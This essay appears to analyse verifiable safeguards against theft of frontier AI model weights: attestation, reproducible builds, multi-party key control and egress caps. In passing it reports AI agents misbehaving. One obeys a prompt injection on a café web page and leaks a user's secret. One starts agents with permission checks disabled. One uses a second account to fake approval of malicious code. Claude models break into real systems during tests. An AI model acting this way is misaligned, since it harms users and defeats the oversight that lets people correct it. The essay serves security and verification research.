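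The check also doesn't cover copies that were never protected by this key. If the lab finishes training a model on ordinary machines, unencrypted weights exist there before the protected system receives them. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest either destroying those weights immediately or doing the final training inside a TEE. Outsiders can confirm the second option much more easily, because they can't inspect weights that the lab says it has deleted.

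### Knowing what the approved program does

A hash identifies a program but does not reveal what the program does. A verifier who receives a list of approved hashes from the lab can confirm only that, in Imamura's words, "something with this digest is running". If the lab approved a program with a hidden upload function, its servers would pass every challenge while sending out the weights.

The verifier therefore needs to know what the program does, and the most direct way is to read its source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic propose sharing the code with everyone who relies on it, or publishing it. Their design makes this easier to accept because the code contains neither the weights nor the architecture. The protected program is a general-purpose loader that receives both as encrypted data. The auditor must confirm that it does nothing with the weights beyond what running the model requires.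 Less code makes this easier to confirm, so the paper advises building the program from an empty starting point and adding only the libraries it needs.

But servers run a binary, the file of machine instructions that a compiler makes from the source code. An intruder on the lab's build server, or the lab itself, could add code during compilation that isn't in the source. An ordinary verifier can't detect this by compiling the source again and comparing hashes, because even untampered builds of the same source often differ in trivial ways, such as the compilation timestamp.

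A reproducible build removes these differences, so the same source always produces an identical binary. The verifier reads the source, compiles it on its own computer and computes the binary's hash. If that hash matches the one signed by the lab's chip, the server loaded the program that the verifier read. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that every stage of the build has to be reproducible, including packaging the program for the TEE. If a lab can't achieve that, specialists can use analysis tools to compare the binary with the source, but this is slower and less conclusive.

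The lab will also want to update the program. A verifier may have approved version 12, but it needs to know if the lab runs version 13 for an afternoon. The lab therefore adds the hash of each new version to a public log that nobody can alter without detection, and the key service releases keys only to versions in the log. The lab could still run a malicious version, but doing so would leave permanent evidence. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* that a dishonest operator might show different logs to different people. Readers can catch this by comparing the logs they see or by relying on independent witnesses.

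A verifier should also check that the lab has removed old versions with known flaws from the approved list. If version 9 has a serious flaw and the key service still accepts its hash, an attacker can start version 9 and use the flaw to take the weights. Security engineers call this "bring your own vulnerable enclave" ("enclave" is a common name for a TEE).

### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

The best-known system that works this way protects users' requests instead of model weights. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, announced in June 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone to process. The phone fills the role that the key service has for weights. It encrypts each request so that only servers whose attested software appears in a public log can read it.

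Apple removed the features that would let its own staff get around this. The servers have no remote shell, the tool administrators normally use to log in and type commands, so nobody can open one even during an outage. They have no general-purpose logging, and staff receive only a limited set of measurements that Apple defined in advance. The servers run only code signed by Apple, and they can't load more code once they are running. These restrictions matter because attestation would be of little use if the approved software let an administrator log in and copy whatever was in memory.

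Apple promised to publish the software for every production version within 90 days of its entry in the log, or when the related updates come out if that is sooner. Outsiders may therefore have to wait until weeks after a version starts handling requests to examine it. Apple publishes source code for only some of the security-critical parts, so researchers have to analyse the rest as binaries. It gives them tools for this, including a version of the server software that runs on a Mac, and pays them for important findings. A rival state checking on weights would probably want the source code before the software ran.

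Apple also tries to establish that the servers are genuine. It takes high-resolution images of their components before sealing the servers, and several of its teams check them again at the data centre while an outside observer watches. Each server then receives a certificate, and phones won't send data to a server without one. Apple (2025) has since issued a SOC 3 report, the public counterpart of a SOC 2 report, on its controls over this provisioning system for the year to July 2025.

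In the original system, Apple made the chips, wrote the software and ran the log, so a user who distrusted Apple had nobody else to rely on. That changed somewhat in June 2026, when Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* described an extension to Google's data centres. The extension uses Intel processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Google's Titan security chip. For any component that could leak users' data if compromised, the attestation depends on at least two roots of trust from independent companies, so stealing one manufacturer's keys would no longer be enough to forge a report. Apple also keeps a tamper-evident ledger of every Google machine in the system.

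Apple believes outsiders should be able to inspect all of the software on these machines, from the firmware up. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla (2026), in *Powering the next era of Confidential AI*, report that Google and Apple built open-source software for the host machines for this reason. When Apple announced the extension, it said the full set of protections would arrive gradually over the summer.

There is less precedent for using attestation to protect frontier models' weights. *OpenPcc* (2026), which presents an open system for running models in TEEs, notes that Anthropic's paper gives a high-level overview but no deployable implementation. It also criticises Google's Private AI Compute, a rival to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, because Google has released neither the source code nor a binary for outsiders to inspect. Private Cloud Compute is good evidence that a large company can run an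 attested service for the public, but weaker evidence that a lab would accept the same restrictions on the machines where its researchers work.

### Checking code that the lab will not publish

A lab may regard the software that runs its models as a trade secret, since it can contain tricks for making them faster. At a hardware security workshop in Athens in the autumn of 2026, Imamura, of the Japanese company Acompany, presented a possible way to let outsiders check such software without seeing it. The lab gives its source code to two programs that run in TEEs. One compiles the code and signs a certificate linking the hash of the source to the hash of the resulting binary. The other runs automated audits on the source, such as security scans, AI code reviews or checks of mathematical proofs, and signs the results.

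Suppose the first certificate states that source 7A produces binary C4, and the second states that source 7A passed a test for code that sends weights to the network. A server then attests that it is running binary C4. The verifier can conclude that the server's program passed the test, even though it has seen only hashes of the program. The verifier still needs to inspect the compiling and auditing programs, which must be public, or it would have to trust the lab about what they do.

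A clean certificate shows only that a particular audit produced particular results, not that the code is safe. The lab could run twenty audits and disclose only the three it passed, so the verifier has to specify in advance which ones it requires. The prototype only checks the syntax of a Python script and runs a standard security scanner on it, which is far simpler than auditing the software that serves a frontier model. The idea is promising for labs and governments that will never share source code, but its value depends on audit tools that can reliably find a well-hidden leak.

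### Attestable Audits

Attestation can also link a claim about a model to a specific file of weights. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a protocol for a lab that won't reveal its weights and an auditor who won't reveal the test questions because the lab could use them to cheat.

The lab may first prepare a compressed copy of the model inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), which signs a statement linking the hash of the copy to the hash of the original. For the audit, the lab and the auditor each check the attestation of a fresh TEE and send it their encrypted material. The TEE runs the tests and publishes the score in a public log, with the hashes of the model and the tests. Later, when a user sends the model a question, another TEE confirms that the weights it has loaded match the hash in the log. It signs the answer along with the audit score,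 so the user knows the answer came from the model the auditor tested.

A verifier worried about theft could adapt this to confirm that a protected server holds the model the lab has declared. An attested program could also report the size of the weights, *W* in the egress-cap formula, so the verifier needn't rely on the lab's figure. The program would need to check that the lab hadn't padded the file.

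Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's cloud, using a small Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The Amazon technology they used couldn't protect a GPU, so they compressed the protected model and ran it on a CPU. They sent the protected model 500 prompts from each of three tests and compared it with unprotected versions.

| Set-up | Cost per 100,000 tokens | Tokens per second | Accuracy on a general-knowledge test |
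|---|---|---|---|
| CPU with a TEE, compressed model | $5.80 | 1.84 | 51.4% |
| CPU without a TEE, compressed model | $2.61 | 2.04 | 52.6% |
| GPU without a TEE, full-precision model | $0.12 | 202 | 58.9% |

The prototype, which ran on a CPU inside a TEE, was roughly 100 times slower than an unprotected GPU and, by the paper's own prices, cost about 48 times as much. The paper's summary gives the cost as 21.7 times, but that figure compares the GPU with a CPU without the TEE. Most of the expense came from not using a GPU. The TEE multiplied the cost of using a CPU by 2.2, mainly because it required renting a larger machine.

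Schnabl and colleagues expected a version with a protected GPU to reduce the overhead to about five times. That now looks pessimistic, since Asad and Grunseid measured an overhead of 1 to 3% a year later on newer hardware. Overhead is now a weak objection to running models in protected hardware, though it was a strong one in 2025.

### Flaws in approved code and permitted outputs

Even perfect hardware can only report which program it loaded. If that program has a flaw, an attacker may be able to take control of it with a specially crafted input. The machine would still report the approved hash, because the attack changes what the program does but not the file measured at start-up. Pattern Labs and Anthropic list many places where such a flaw could occur, including the operating system and the standard libraries for running models. These contain far more code than the small loader an auditor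 would like to read.

CORDE, a system from late 2026 by Shiina and colleagues, illustrates the difficulty. It includes a tool that automatically checks part of the code for an AI agent. The tool examined 41,622 program statements and found no forbidden leaks. But it didn't examine vLLM, the widely used software that runs the model, which Shiina and colleagues trusted not to communicate with the outside.

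The other gap is the program's intended output. A server with no function for exporting weights still has to send out answers, and a TEE doesn't restrict what they contain. Schnabl and colleagues acknowledge that someone might extract a model by sending it carefully chosen prompts. Duddu and He conclude that running a model in a TEE isn't enough to keep users' data private, because the model may repeat one person's secrets in its answer to another.

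CORDE addresses this by making the software record the exact data, recipient and reason for every disclosure in a tamper-evident log before the disclosure happens. The user can read the log later. In one demonstration, a user told an agent a secret, asked it not to pass the secret on, and then asked it to look up a café's opening hours. The café's web page contained a malicious instruction to send the secret to another address, and the agent obeyed without telling the user. The software was running exactly as approved, so attestation gave no warning, but the log contained the outgoing request and the user could find the leak. Across 723 test tasks, logging slowed the agent by only 0.44%.

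This kind of log would be less useful against someone stealing weights, who could hide pieces of them in normal-looking answers. Shiina and colleagues assume that the company running the service won't hide data this way, because the record would remain for others to examine. A thief might accept that risk, since the weights would be gone by the time anyone decoded the log. An egress cap would still slow the thief down, however well they disguised the data.

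## The case for requiring several people to approve access

A key service that decrypts weights only for approved programs is no safer than the process for approving those programs. If one engineer can add a program to the approved list alone, that engineer can take the weights. Under multi-party access, an engineer needs a colleague's agreement to change the list, release the key or move the weights.

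Software is bad at catching insiders because their requests look legitimate, coming from the right account on an approved laptop with the right security key. A colleague who has to approve the request may know that the engineer making it has changed projects and no longer needs the model weights. Requiring several approvers also makes theft riskier, because an insider who needs an accomplice has to sound out a colleague, who may report the approach.

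Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security*, a post from July 2023, called "two-party control" necessary for advanced AI systems. It pointed to vaults that open only with two people's keys, and to similar double checks in medicine, food production and finance. The best-known precedent is the American two-person rule for nuclear weapons. In a missile launch centre, two officers must turn their keys together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. The rule also covers maintenance, where each person must know the task well enough to recognise a wrong or unauthorised step.

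A lab could easily neglect to make sure that approvers understand requests and examine them carefully. An approver who can't tell a routine request from a theft provides no real check, and even a competent one may stop looking. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic says staff review unfamiliar commands before its coding agent runs them. Even simple attempts to make a command look relevant seem to get past the reviewers, probably because almost every command is harmless and people grow careless. Requests for weights are presumably rarer and get more attention, but researchers who need the weights every day could fall into the same habit.

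### Approval by software

The simplest way to enforce the rule is an approval workflow. In the version Anthropic described in 2025, an employee who needs the weights authenticates with a physical security key, gives a justification and waits for a second person to approve the request. The permission expires automatically after a limited period. A thief who takes over one employee's account is therefore less likely to get the weights.

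Approval software typically works by adding the requester to a list of people who may read the weights when a colleague clicks "approve", and removing them later. An administrator who can edit the list directly can get access without a colleague's approval. The lab can require a second approval for administrators too, but people still have to administer that requirement and repair the system when it breaks, and they may be able to bypass it.

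AI agents make bypasses more likely. According to rud.is, an Anthropic employee's agent, because of old instructions, started more agents with their permission checks switched off on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Staff found out only because one of the new agents deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

An approval workflow also counts accounts, which may not belong to separate people. rud.is reports that in tests by the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, an AI agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and used a second account it controlled to fake approval of the change. Anyone can open an account on a public project, but not inside a lab. An intruder who has taken over two employees' accounts could still fake approval in much the same way, unless each approval requires somebody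 to touch a physical key.

Anthropic says its protections are meant to stop only unsophisticated insiders. In the February report, sophisticated insiders include anyone who has persistent access to systems that process weights or who can request temporary access. That includes the people whose requests the second employee reviews, so Anthropic isn't relying on this control to stop a trusted engineer. The definition also allows for some people having persistent access, whereas *Frontier Model Security* recommended that nobody have it in critical systems.

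According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which theft of weights would not significantly raise the risk of catastrophe even if malicious insiders had high levels of access. Outsiders can't judge how far Anthropic's own workflow falls short of that standard, because the company redacted part of the description. It gave public safety as the reason in February, but intellectual property in its later report on the risks of Claude Mythos Preview.

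### Splitting the key

A lab can encrypt the model weights and divide the decryption key into *n* shares, so that any *k* holders can rebuild the key together and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. An administrator who edits the access list to bypass the other approvers then gets only an encrypted file.

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the standard method, called secret sharing, in 1979. Suppose the key is the number 30, and any two of three holders should be able to recover it. The lab picks a random number, say 12, and draws a line:

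$$f(x) = 30 + 12x$$

The first holder receives the line's height at *x* = 1, which is 42. The second receives 54, the height at *x* = 2, and the third receives 66, the height at *x* = 3. The lab destroys its record of the key, 30, and the slope, 12. If the first and third holders meet, they can calculate that the line rises by 24 over two steps, or 12 per step. Subtracting 12 from 42 gives them the height at *x* = 0, which is the key. The first holder alone has only one point, and a line through that point could give any key.

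To require three holders, the lab adds an *x*² term, because it takes three points to determine such a curve. In general, a quorum of *k* requires a polynomial of degree *k* − 1. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock's, so a single share doesn't narrow the range of possible keys.

When the holders combine their shares, the computer that joins them briefly holds the whole key. Anyone who controls that computer can copy the key and use it without the other holders. A hardware security module (HSM) is meant to prevent this. This tamper-resistant device generates and uses the key internally and never releases it in readable form. The lab can set it to act only after a quorum of holders, say three of seven, have inserted their smart cards and entered their PINs. The network's administrators can't override that setting. However, the whole key is now inside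 one device, so the protection depends on that device's design and firmware.

In both designs, people approve the release of the key but do not control what happens to it afterward. If the quorum releases the key to somebody's laptop, it has to trust that person completely, so it is much safer to release the key only into an attested TEE. Three people also can't insert smart cards every time one of thousands of servers restarts. A lab would probably reserve the quorum for rare decisions, such as approving a new program or moving the weights to another site, and let the key service handle restarts.

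### The SL5 rules

Control AC-3(2) in the draft SL5 standard by Thiergart and colleagues requires two people to authorise sensitive commands, especially those involving the protected models or their keys. The lab may enforce this with either split keys or an approval workflow. A verifier who is told that a lab complies with AC-3(2) therefore still has to ask whether an administrator could bypass the two-person requirement.

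At least one of the two people who approve access must be a custodian from the highest of the draft's five tiers of staff vetting. One reason to require two people is that private companies can't vet their employees thoroughly enough to exclude a sophisticated spy. The government catalogue that the draft draws on advises organisations to consider rotating the duty, which makes it harder for two people to plan a theft together. It also warns that requiring a second approval can be risky where public safety depends on an immediate response.

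Control PE-2(3) applies the same idea to rooms. Two authorised people must be present at all times in the areas that house the protected network, and only top-tier custodians may enter without an escort. A custodian must stay with everyone else, including vendors and staff in the second-highest tier, and the lab logs everything they do. An inspector at the door can see whether people follow this rule. The rule also helps protect the encrypted drives that carry large transfers past the egress cap, since a technician alone with a drive could swap or copy it unseen.

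### What a second approver is worth

Suppose a lab has 20 custodians, and each has a 2% chance per year of coming under an attacker's control through bribery, blackmail or a stolen credential. If these events are independent, the chance that the attacker gains at least *k* custodians is:

$$P_k = 1 - \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \binom{20}{i}\, 0.02^{\,i}\; 0.98^{\,20-i}$$

The last column of the table adds a 1% chance that a single event gives the attacker enough custodians to meet the quorum.

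| Custodians needed | Yearly chance if all are independent | With a 1% common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 34% |
| 2 | 6.0% | 6.9% |
| 3 | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 0.06% | 1.1% |

If the custodians are independent, requiring a second approver cuts the chance of theft by a factor of between five and six, and requiring a third cuts it by a further factor of more than eight. These are large gains for a little inconvenience. They depend heavily on the assumed 2% chance that an attacker gains any one custodian, which is only an illustration. At 5%, the chance that an attacker gains at least two of the 20 rises from 6% to 26%.

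Reducing the number of custodians can help as much as enlarging the quorum. With five custodians instead of 20, the chance that an attacker gains two in a year falls to 0.4%, which is lower than for a quorum of three among 20. This is because five people form only ten possible pairs, compared with 190 for 20 people. The SL5 rule about top-tier custodians has a similar effect. If five of the 20 custodians are top-tier and one of them must take part in every approval, the chance that an attacker gains a pair able to approve access falls from 6% to 2.8%. However, a small group is harder to reach at night, and a few lost cards could lock the lab out of its own weights.

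A common cause might be a flaw in the laptops that all the custodians use, or an executive who can order all of them to approve. If *c* is its yearly chance, the total is

$$c + (1 - c)\,P_k$$

which can never fall below *c*. At a *c* of 1%, going from three approvers to four lowers the total from 1.7% to 1.1%, and further approvers achieve almost nothing. Halving *c* would bring the three-approver figure down to 1.2% without adding anyone. A lab that already requires three approvals would probably do better to give its custodians different managers and different equipment than to appoint a fourth.

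### What a verifier can confirm

The quorum setting is easy to test. If the lab says its HSM needs three holders, the verifier can watch two try and fail, then succeed when a third joins them. The verifier can also count the cards, and some HSMs can sign a statement of their settings.

Anyone who held the whole key before the lab split it may have kept a copy, and these checks would not reveal that. The verifier should therefore attend the key's creation, which cryptographers call a key ceremony. A new HSM generates the key in front of witnesses and issues the cards, and the lab re-encrypts the weights with the new key. Copies of the weights encrypted with the old key remain a danger until the lab destroys them.

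Logs are useful if the verifier can tell that they are complete. If an HSM numbers each use of the key, the verifier can spot omissions. For example, if the HSM's counter stands at 412 and the log has 409 entries, three uses are missing from the log. Logs can also give some evidence of whether approvers pay attention. Somebody who approved 600 requests in a year, mostly within ten seconds, and refused none probably isn't reading them. Anthropic aims to have comprehensive central records of its critical AI development work by January 2027, and to use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by human and AI insiders. An auditor with access to such records could check much more than who approved what, but the lab would still be keeping the records itself.

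It is much harder to establish that the holders are independent. One person may have two cards because a colleague left theirs in a drawer. Two holders may be married, or the same intelligence service may have recruited both. A verifier can interview the holders and require them to work in different departments, which would rule out the most obvious cases. But it cannot measure *c*, which accounts for more than half of the remaining risk once the quorum reaches three.

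### Giving the verifier a share of the key

A verifier who wants at least one independent holder could take a share of the key. That share has to be compulsory, because in an ordinary three-of-seven scheme the six holders at the lab could act without the verifier. The lab could first split the key into two parts that are both necessary. If the key were 30, the parts could be 12 and 18. The lab would then divide the 12 among five of its staff, so that any two could recover it, and give the 18 to the verifier.

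As long as the two parts of the key are only ever combined inside attested hardware, the verifier would know that nobody had decrypted that copy of the weights without its participation. It would also know the date of every release, and it would not need to see the weights to know either. A chief executive could order every custodian at the lab to approve a release and still not get the key. Like attestation, the verifier's share would not prove anything about copies encrypted under other keys.

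The internet already relies on a similar arrangement. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet addresses, keeps the master signing key for the domain name system in HSMs at two sites. It assigns seven outside volunteers to each site, and at least three must take part before it can use the key, in a ceremony that it broadcasts. But ICANN needs that key only a few times a year, whereas a lab may need its weights at any hour.

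A lab would worry about outages if an outside verifier held a required share of the key. If a data centre lost power overnight and every server had to fetch the key again, an absent verifier could keep the service down until morning. Using the verifier's share only for rare decisions would largely solve this, but the verifier could still veto those decisions. A regulator could withhold approval to win a concession unrelated to security. A government that used the model for its defence would give a rival a way to block an urgent update in a crisis. The government could divide the verifier's share among three neutral bodies and let any two approve, so that no single body could block a decision, but it would still depend on foreigners' consent.

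The verifier might also decline to take part. A regulator involved in every release will be partly blamed if one goes wrong, and its office becomes a target for thieves, even though its share is useless on its own.

Rival states would more easily accept a system that notifies the verifier but gives it no veto. The HSM would send the verifier a signed, numbered message each time it used the key, and the lab would keep full control. If the lab blocked message 58, the verifier would notice the gap when message 59 arrived. But the weights might be gone by then, and a lab that had stolen its own model, or whose government had ordered the theft, might never send message 59.

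## The case that checkable controls leave the main risk open

Sceptics of checkable controls mostly accept that the controls can work as described, but they doubt that the controls deal with the largest part of the risk. A verifier could measure every cable, check every server's signature and hold a share of the key while a foreign government was already running a stolen copy of the model. Some sceptics also think that checking the controls could make a lab less secure.

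### Ruling out a theft

Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that in verification of every kind, it is harder to prove that something is absent than that it is present. A state can prove that it has nuclear weapons by detonating one, but no comparable demonstration would prove that it has none. The theft of model weights is particularly hard to rule out because a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Harack and colleagues consider it extremely difficult to show credibly that nobody has copied a piece of data.

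They think some kinds of verification can work, and that a few years of serious work could let states check each other's data-centre computing. Inspectors already cope with the imbalance by concentrating on what the other side has declared, such as a list of sites, and looking for omissions by other means, including spying. They also track scarce inputs. If a state has 100,000 AI chips and inspectors know what 95,000 of them are doing, only 5,000 are free for secret work, unless the state has also made chips in secret. Tracking inputs doesn't work for copies of a model, which take almost no resources to make, so an inspector who has found 99 well-guarded copies still doesn't know whether there is a hundredth.

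Anthropic faced a version of this problem in 2026. Its paper *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, after a misconfiguration in an outside party's test environment let them reach the internet. According to thezvi, the company noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past tests. In a follow-up letter, Rep. Casar's office in the US House of Representatives complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether it could affirm, having reviewed 141,006 test runs, that these three incidents were the only ones. That question is hard to answer even for a company searching its own records. It is harder for a verifier to establish whether anyone has ever copied the weights, because the search must cover a longer period and an opponent who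 was trying to leave no trace.

Sceptics conclude that confirming a control doesn't show whether somebody has compromised the lab. Even a search that finds no intruders barely changes the odds of a compromise, and confirming a control doesn't involve searching for intruders. A cap also does nothing about weights that left before the lab installed it.

The best reply is that a cap on outgoing data limits the damage from a theft even if nobody detects the theft. At 1 megabit per second, an intruder who stayed for Mandiant's median of 122 days could remove no more than 1.3 TB. That is about a quarter of a 5 TB model, and probably of little use without the rest. The claim that "no more than 1.3 TB has left through this exit since March" is also negative, but a verifier can support it with a measurement. Because the cap makes outgoing data scarce, inspectors can count it much as they count chips.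 An intruder could still take several smaller models whole within the same 1.3 TB, so the reply only works for large ones.

Arms control offers some support for this reasoning. Harack and colleagues note that states did not agree to ban chemical weapons until they had solved verification, which took decades. Yet states accepted a ban on biological weapons with no verification protocol, partly because the great powers thought secret violations were unlikely to threaten them seriously. States can tolerate more uncertainty when an undetected violation would do less harm, and a cap reduces that harm. Multi-party access and attestation only make a theft less likely. If a thief gets past them and there is no cap, the thief can take the whole model, so the sceptics' objection weakens the case for these two protections more than the case for a cap.

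### Thieves who take another route

A thief needs only one way to reach the weights, so much of the risk can remain even after a verifier confirms that one control is excellent. Suppose that 60% of the total risk comes through the network and 40% from everything else, including dishonest staff and copies kept elsewhere, and that a cap removes 90% of the network risk. The cap then removes 54% of the total risk, and 46% remains.

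Thieves who can no longer use the network may also try something else. If a share *s* of the risk that the cap removed reappears on other routes, the total remaining is:

$$R = 0.46 + 0.54s$$

If half of it reappears, 73% of the original risk remains. If all of it does, the cap has achieved nothing.

Improving the cap would hardly reduce the risk. Before any switching, even a perfect cap would leave a 40% risk, only six percentage points lower than with the original cap. Halving the risk on the other routes would lower the total by 20 points. A verifier with money for one more inspection should probably spend it on those routes rather than on measuring the same cable more precisely.

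These figures are invented, and nobody has good ones for a real lab, but it is realistic to expect attackers to adapt. Harack and colleagues warn that if states strengthen the protections on hardware, people trying to evade the rules may turn to cyberattacks, and that new hardware can introduce vulnerabilities. Attackers may also find it easiest to go through another company. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, an online essay about Anthropic's safety policy, argues that corporate spies at Amazon and Google could extract Claude's weights without much difficulty, though at great risk to their employers' business and reputation. The argument rests partly on an inference that Anthropic's own suppliers lacked some of the data-centre protections it had recommended, because those protections were not standard practice. This is only modest evidence about the data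 centres, but it is a good reason to ask who else has access to the machines.

Defenders of the cap can answer that the attack routes are less separate than the example implies. Anthropic sorts attacks on its weights into six categories: employees' devices, suppliers, physical attacks, cloud infrastructure, privilege escalation (gaining more access than an account should have) and exfiltration. Most of these are stages of the same theft. A thief who starts with a hacked laptop or a corrupted supplier usually still has to send the weights out over the network, where the cap applies. If every copy of the weights is behind the cap, the cap protects against far more than one of the six categories.

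Switching also has drawbacks, since a thief who chose the network presumably found it easier or safer than the alternatives. Harack and colleagues say cyberattacks are frequent partly because it is hard to prove who carried them out, which makes the threat of punishment less credible. Bribery and burglary carry more risk of arrest, so *s* should be well below one for most thieves.

A state that badly wants the weights may try every route at once instead of switching when one is blocked. Suppose its hackers have a 50% chance of success and its recruiters, working independently, have a 40% chance of finding a willing insider. The chance that at least one succeeds is 70%. A cap that cuts the hackers' chance to 5% lowers the total to 43%, which is a substantial improvement, but no cap could bring the total below the recruiters' 40%.

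### Protections that are easy to show

If a certificate, a government contract or a treaty depends on controls that outsiders can confirm, a lab has a reason to spend its money on those controls. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how rewarding people for the measurable part of their work can draw effort away from the rest. Suppose a lab can afford only one of two projects. A new cap would cut the yearly chance of theft from 10% to 8%, and a better team of investigators would cut it to 5%. A verifier can measure the cap but has no good way to judge the investigators. The lab buys the cap to get its certificate, which leaves the yearly chance of theft three percentage points higher than if it had chosen the investigators.

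thezvi raises a similar concern about Anthropic's tests of its models' behaviour, arguing that a company that knows what it will measure is likely to manage the measurement. He also doubts that a list of eight dangers, each with an answer, tells readers much about the dangers nobody listed, because the company prepared for those eight. A verifier who checks only the controls that a lab has announced has the same difficulty.

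The evidence from other audited industries is thin. Mitch and colleagues compared seven American security regimes in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care. Where requirements, verification, enforcement or leadership were poorly developed, firms complied less and their security measures had gaps more often. This suggests that firms respond to what inspectors examine, which both sides of the argument depend on. But it doesn't show whether firms neglected something more useful in order to comply.

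Two well-known failures suggest that checks can draw effort away from the main risk. The American retailer Target said that assessors had certified it under the payment-card industry's security standard in September 2013, about two months before thieves began stealing some 40 million card numbers from it. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and run cleanly only while it lasted. Neither case is conclusive, because the thieves might have breached Target even without a certification scheme, and Volkswagen was cheating, which is different from putting honest effort into the wrong place.

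The sceptics' comparison may also be unfair, because without a verifier the lab in the example might have bought neither the cap nor the investigators. Labs can also be wrong about whether their safeguards are switched on. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that filters meant to stop Claude from helping with biological weapons did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. According to rud.is, the same setting also disabled the record of what the filters would have flagged, so that record could not reveal the problem. Anthropic later searched the transcripts it had kept and found no evidence of concerning misuse. A tester could have found the gap in an afternoon by sending a few forbidden requests from a contractor's account. These filters guard against misuse, but a lab could be just as wrong about its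 egress cap, so a simple outside test would be equally valuable there.

A verifier can reduce the distortion by rewarding results as well as particular controls. Mitch and colleagues outline an American regulator that would combine fixed rules with outcome-based ones and protect whistleblowers. If the regulator's penetration testers can choose how to attack, a lab gets credit for whatever stops them, including good investigators. This remedy suits a national regulator much better than a treaty, since few governments would let a rival's hackers attack their leading lab.

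### What an inspector can take home

The verifier may be one of the states that a lab most wants to keep out. If that state's scientists learned during an inspection where the only exit was, who made the rate limiter and which 20 people could approve access, its spies would know which targets to try first.

Inspections that show whether a country is complying with an agreement can also reveal its secrets, which Harack and colleagues call the trade-off between transparency and security. Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations weapons inspectors partly because he feared they would reveal how his security forces worked and so help foreign powers attack his regime. The ban on biological weapons lacks a verification protocol partly because effective checks could have exposed the trade secrets of civilian biotechnology companies. The trade-off is worst when the information is very sensitive and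 the check reveals more of it than the agreement requires. It disappears if a rival's spies already know everything the inspection would reveal.

Anthropic regards some details of its security as dangerous to publish. It removed an appendix from its February 2026 risk report for public safety reasons. In August, it withheld the caveats on six of the ten protections for its model weights. It also withheld specific weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents, to keep them out of search indexes and AI training data, rud.is reports. Outsiders can't tell whether a withheld caveat would help a thief or merely embarrass the company.

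A lab can show the full text to a few trusted people. Anthropic gave its technical staff access to the redacted passages of its April 2026 report, promised some external reviewers access, and said it would ask reviewers whether the redactions were appropriate. Giving outsiders access can also improve security. According to rud.is, a staff member of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring system and found several new vulnerabilities, some of which the company has since fixed. But a rival state has little reason to believe a reviewer the lab chose, and the lab has good reason not to admit one the rival picked.

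It is better to use protections that still work when an enemy understands them. In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs proposed that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design, as long as the key stays secret. Likewise, a thief who knows the speed of a slow cable still can't make it faster, and a three-person quorum is no weaker when everyone knows the number. Harack and colleagues think that a check that confirmed compliance and revealed nothing else might avoid the trade-off completely.

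Other protections depend on secrecy. An alarm for unusual traffic is much less useful once a thief knows how much traffic sets it off. The custodians' names would help a foreign intelligence service decide whom to recruit, but a verifier can't check whether the custodians are independent without knowing who they are. A rival state will therefore probably be allowed to inspect cables and signatures but see very little of the alarms and the staff. If labs do neglect what nobody checks, a treaty between rivals could leave the protections that depend on alarms and staff weak.

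### Where the two sides disagree

How much the objections matter depends largely on three questions of fact. One is whether model weights are still large compared with the data a lab must send out each day. If they are, a cap on outgoing data can limit an undetected theft to a fragment of the model. If the weights are only as large as a few days of ordinary traffic, a thief could take the whole model without exceeding the cap, and the sceptics' objection stands.

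The two sides also disagree about whether an outsider can trust hardware that the lab owns. A rate limiter that raises its limit when it receives a hidden signal, or a chip that signs false statements, could pass an inspection without protecting anything.

Finally, they disagree about which people and which copies of the weights the checks don't cover. Those people and copies account for much of the 40% that no cap could remove in the worked example, and the true share could be much smaller or larger.

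## Are weights still large enough for a cap to stop theft?

An egress cap has to leave room for the answers a lab's customers need, so how long it can delay a theft depends on how large the model's weights are compared with a day of those answers. For a lab that serves the public, the two are probably about equal now, so a cap alone would delay a theft by days at most. Although a thief can shrink the weights, the lab can gain time by shrinking its answers and checking them for hidden data.

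### A day of text and a frontier model

Few labs publish the size of their best models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 3 and Grok 4, made by his company xAI, have 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion. Labs commonly store a parameter in four or eight bits, so 3 trillion parameters fill 1.5 to 3 TB and 6 trillion fill 3 to 6 TB. Anthropic describes its weights as "multi-terabyte", which fits that range.

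Traffic is harder to estimate. OpenAI's API handled about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October 2025, not counting ChatGPT. Most were probably customer input, which doesn't count towards an outbound limit. If a tenth were output (a guess based on traffic through the reseller OpenRouter) and each token took two bytes, the API sent out about 1.7 TB a day. Google handled about 1 quadrillion tokens a month in July 2025, which would be about 6.7 TB of output a day on the same assumptions.

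These estimates are already old. Google's total had doubled in two months, and at that pace its output would have passed 100 TB a day by March 2026. But the totals cover every model a company runs, including small ones that nobody would break in to steal. A lab can give its best model a separate exit, and the reasoning that a model writes before it answers can stay inside.

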